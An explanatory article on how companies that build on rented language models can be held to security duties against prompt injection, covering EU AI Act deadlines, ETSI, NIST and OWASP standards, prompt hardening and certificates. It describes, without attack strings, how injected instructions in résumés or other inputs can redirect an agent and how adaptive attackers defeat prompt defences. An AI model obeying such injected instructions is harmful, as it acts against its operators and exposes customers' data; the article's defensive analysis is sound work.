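The EU's AI Act includes duties on robustness and security testing, but most companies that rent a model don't yet have to meet them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have begun to apply (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists the new dates for high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the date for the most capable models.

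| Duty | Who has to comply | From |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (Article 55) | The models' makers | 2 August 2025 |
| Robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment (Article 15) | The systems' providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI built into regulated products (Article 15) | The systems' providers | 2 August 2028 |

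The maker's tests under Article 55 concern the model, so they can't reveal that the retailer's payment code accepts a field the model fills in without checking it. Article 15 is closer to a deployer's problems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an injection that changes an agent's behaviour fits the description.

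The mail assistant is probably not a high-risk system, because ordinary customer service isn't one of the listed areas, but a tool that filters job applications is high-risk. If the retailer built such a tool on a rented model, it could count as the tool's provider, even though another company made the model. The retailer would then have to protect the tool from applicants who hide instructions in their résumés. ETSI notes that companies that create or adapt AI systems can be providers under the Act when they put those systems into service.

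Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and leaves the details to technical standards. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one the EU has commissioned and officially listed for the Act, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, so providers had none to follow for robustness.

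EN 304 223 doesn't fill this gap. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* calls it the first globally applicable European standard focused on securing AI, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. But *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry for the standard from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no related directive or regulation. A company can follow the standard voluntarily and use it to show that it took care, but doing so gives it no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

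NIST's profile is also voluntary, and it was still unfinished in May 2026. NIST held three working sessions on it that spring, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*, which uses a different name for the same project. The roadmap in its *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) put another public draft and a workshop before the final version.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is older than the AI Act, matters more for the mail assistant. It requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate measures and, where appropriate, to test them regularly. It makes no exception for data that leaks through a language model. An attack that obtained customers' addresses would therefore raise the question of whether the retailer had tested its assistant, even though the AI Act doesn't require that testing.

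### Demand from buyers and insurers

Buyers can create a standard faster than lawmakers can. OWASP intends AISVS to be used in procurement as well as in audits, so the hotel chain could copy the relevant level 2 requirements into its contract with the retailer. If several large customers did the same, suppliers would prepare the evidence in advance. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, says buyers increasingly demand independent assurance of services that use AI. He has an interest in that demand and was referring to testers' use of AI, but buyers of AI applications have at least as much reason to ask for assurance.

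Insurers could have a similar influence. Many already ask applicants for cyber insurance about ordinary measures such as two-factor authentication, and could add a question about AI red-teaming. They would have trouble setting a price because few losses have been recorded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that experts put prompt injection first in OWASP's latest list of risks. It would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

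OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but companies may also record an injection as a data leak or an agent's mistake, and some never learn the cause, as Cline's uncertain case suggests. Or attackers may still have easier ways to make money. An insurer would set very different premiums depending on which explanation is right, but can't tell which from the number of incidents.

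### Three views of hardening

Supporters of a separate baseline can argue that hardening is the one defence every developer can apply today. It costs little and needs no new software or access to the model's internals. Many applications still have errors that a short checklist would catch, such as secrets in the prompt or untrusted text in the system message. Nguyen and colleagues found that detailed rules clearly help against some attacks.

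The decline of SQL injection offers some support for this view. These attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few were protected. David C credits better defaults and approaches with making them rare. Software for building AI applications could likewise put outside text in a separate message by default, generate a new tag for each request and refuse to send a prompt that contains an access key. Developers who had never heard of hardening would then get its basic measures automatically. But the new database default enforced a boundary, whereas a tag only makes a boundary easier for the model to follow.

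That difference is the strongest reason to treat hardening as a minor aid. A rule in a system prompt depends on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate, so it fails whenever an injection succeeds. David C warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Supporters of this view can also point to how quickly hardening loses its value. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, well-known prompt techniques barely delayed an adaptive attacker on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the strongest models on the mock ticket shop needed no hardening. An organisation that trained staff and auditors in prompt wording might find the skill useless against skilled attackers and unnecessary with strong models. This would not hold everywhere, because many applications run on weaker models and many attackers are not persistent, but it is still a good argument against building a profession around the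 wording of prompts.

Others would make hardening one part of application security, the established discipline of designing and testing software so that attackers can't misuse it. OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of language-model risks, wants "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity similarly recommends limiting what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. Both work for companies that sell security products, but David C, who has nothing to sell, gives similar advice.

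The rest of OWASP's list also supports this view. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the list includes supply chains, poisoned data, uncontrolled resource use and careless handling of a model's output, none of which better wording would fix. The 2026 edition also widened "System Prompt Leakage" into "Hidden Context Exposure", according to Akamai. The retailer therefore has to protect the order records and notes in the model's input as well as the prompt.

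Treating prompt hardening as part of application security is practical because the organisations, budgets and auditors already exist. OWASP modelled AISVS on its older standard for web applications, and has published a guide that connects its AI advice to established security and compliance frameworks. A company that already reviews code and commissions penetration tests can add prompts to both. The risk is that the prompts are checked only superficially. A web tester with a fixed number of days may try three well-known injections, see them fail and go back to testing the login page. To prevent this, the contract should specify goals and a minimum number of adaptive attempts for the model as well as the code.

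This is the most convincing of the three views, because it keeps the useful parts of a hardening checklist without relying on them. It also suggests that companies can standardise how they document prompts, when they test them and which controls must still work if the prompt fails. Standardising the wording of prompts is much less likely to succeed.

### The same words on another model

A prompt that protects one model may not protect another, as Wang and colleagues showed with separators. An auditor who approved a prompt because it matched a recommended text would be ignoring the model, which the text doesn't mention but which affects how well the prompt works.

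Server baselines have a milder form of this problem. The Center for Internet Security publishes separate lists for different operating systems and versions, since a setting may disappear or change its meaning in a new release. Someone could in principle publish a tested prompt for each version of each model. But a server setting does the same thing in any organisation, while a system prompt also has to describe the application's task, and changing that description can alter the effect of the rest of the prompt. Testing a recommended prompt in a mail assistant would therefore provide little evidence of how well the same defensive sentences work in a coding tool.

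A standard can avoid the problem by prescribing a testing process instead of the prompt's wording. The retailer would have to record which model version its prompt runs on, test the two together, and repeat the test before switching to another version. ETSI's requirement to rerun evaluations on released models is a step towards this. It would be stronger if it also specified what to rerun, since a company could meet it with a general test of the model that leaves out the company's own prompt and tools.

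This approach takes more work than reading a checklist. A fair standard would let a small business skip most of the tests if its assistant could not pay out money or look up customers' data.

### What a certificate would be worth

ISC2's planned certificate is for people and CREST accredits firms, so neither shows that a particular application is secure. A supplier could still put both logos on its website next to the words "AI security", and few customers would know that the logos don't apply to the product itself.

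A certificate for an application would raise a statistical problem as well. Suppose it required that no attack succeed in 100 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the application would pass with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. A supplier that could commission three such tests and show only the best would get at least one pass with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.37)^3 ≈ 75%.

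The application would be as weak as before, even though nobody had lied. To prevent this, the certifying body would have to register each test before it starts and publish how many failed.

Certificates also go out of date. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a specification for continuous, automated conformity assessment, arguing that one-off audits no longer suffice for AI systems that keep changing. Automated checks can confirm every day that the refund limit is still in place and that the prompt in use matches the approved version, but they are less suited to determining whether a new attack works.

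Certificates can be useful despite these weaknesses. Penetration test reports and server audits have also misled buyers, but requiring them has forced many companies to fix obvious flaws. A certificate for the mail assistant would do more good than harm if it named the tested version, the attacker's resources and the controls that hold even when the model fails. It should also lapse when the retailer changes the model, the prompt or the tools. The hotel chain would then need to ask only for the certificate and a list of changes since the test.
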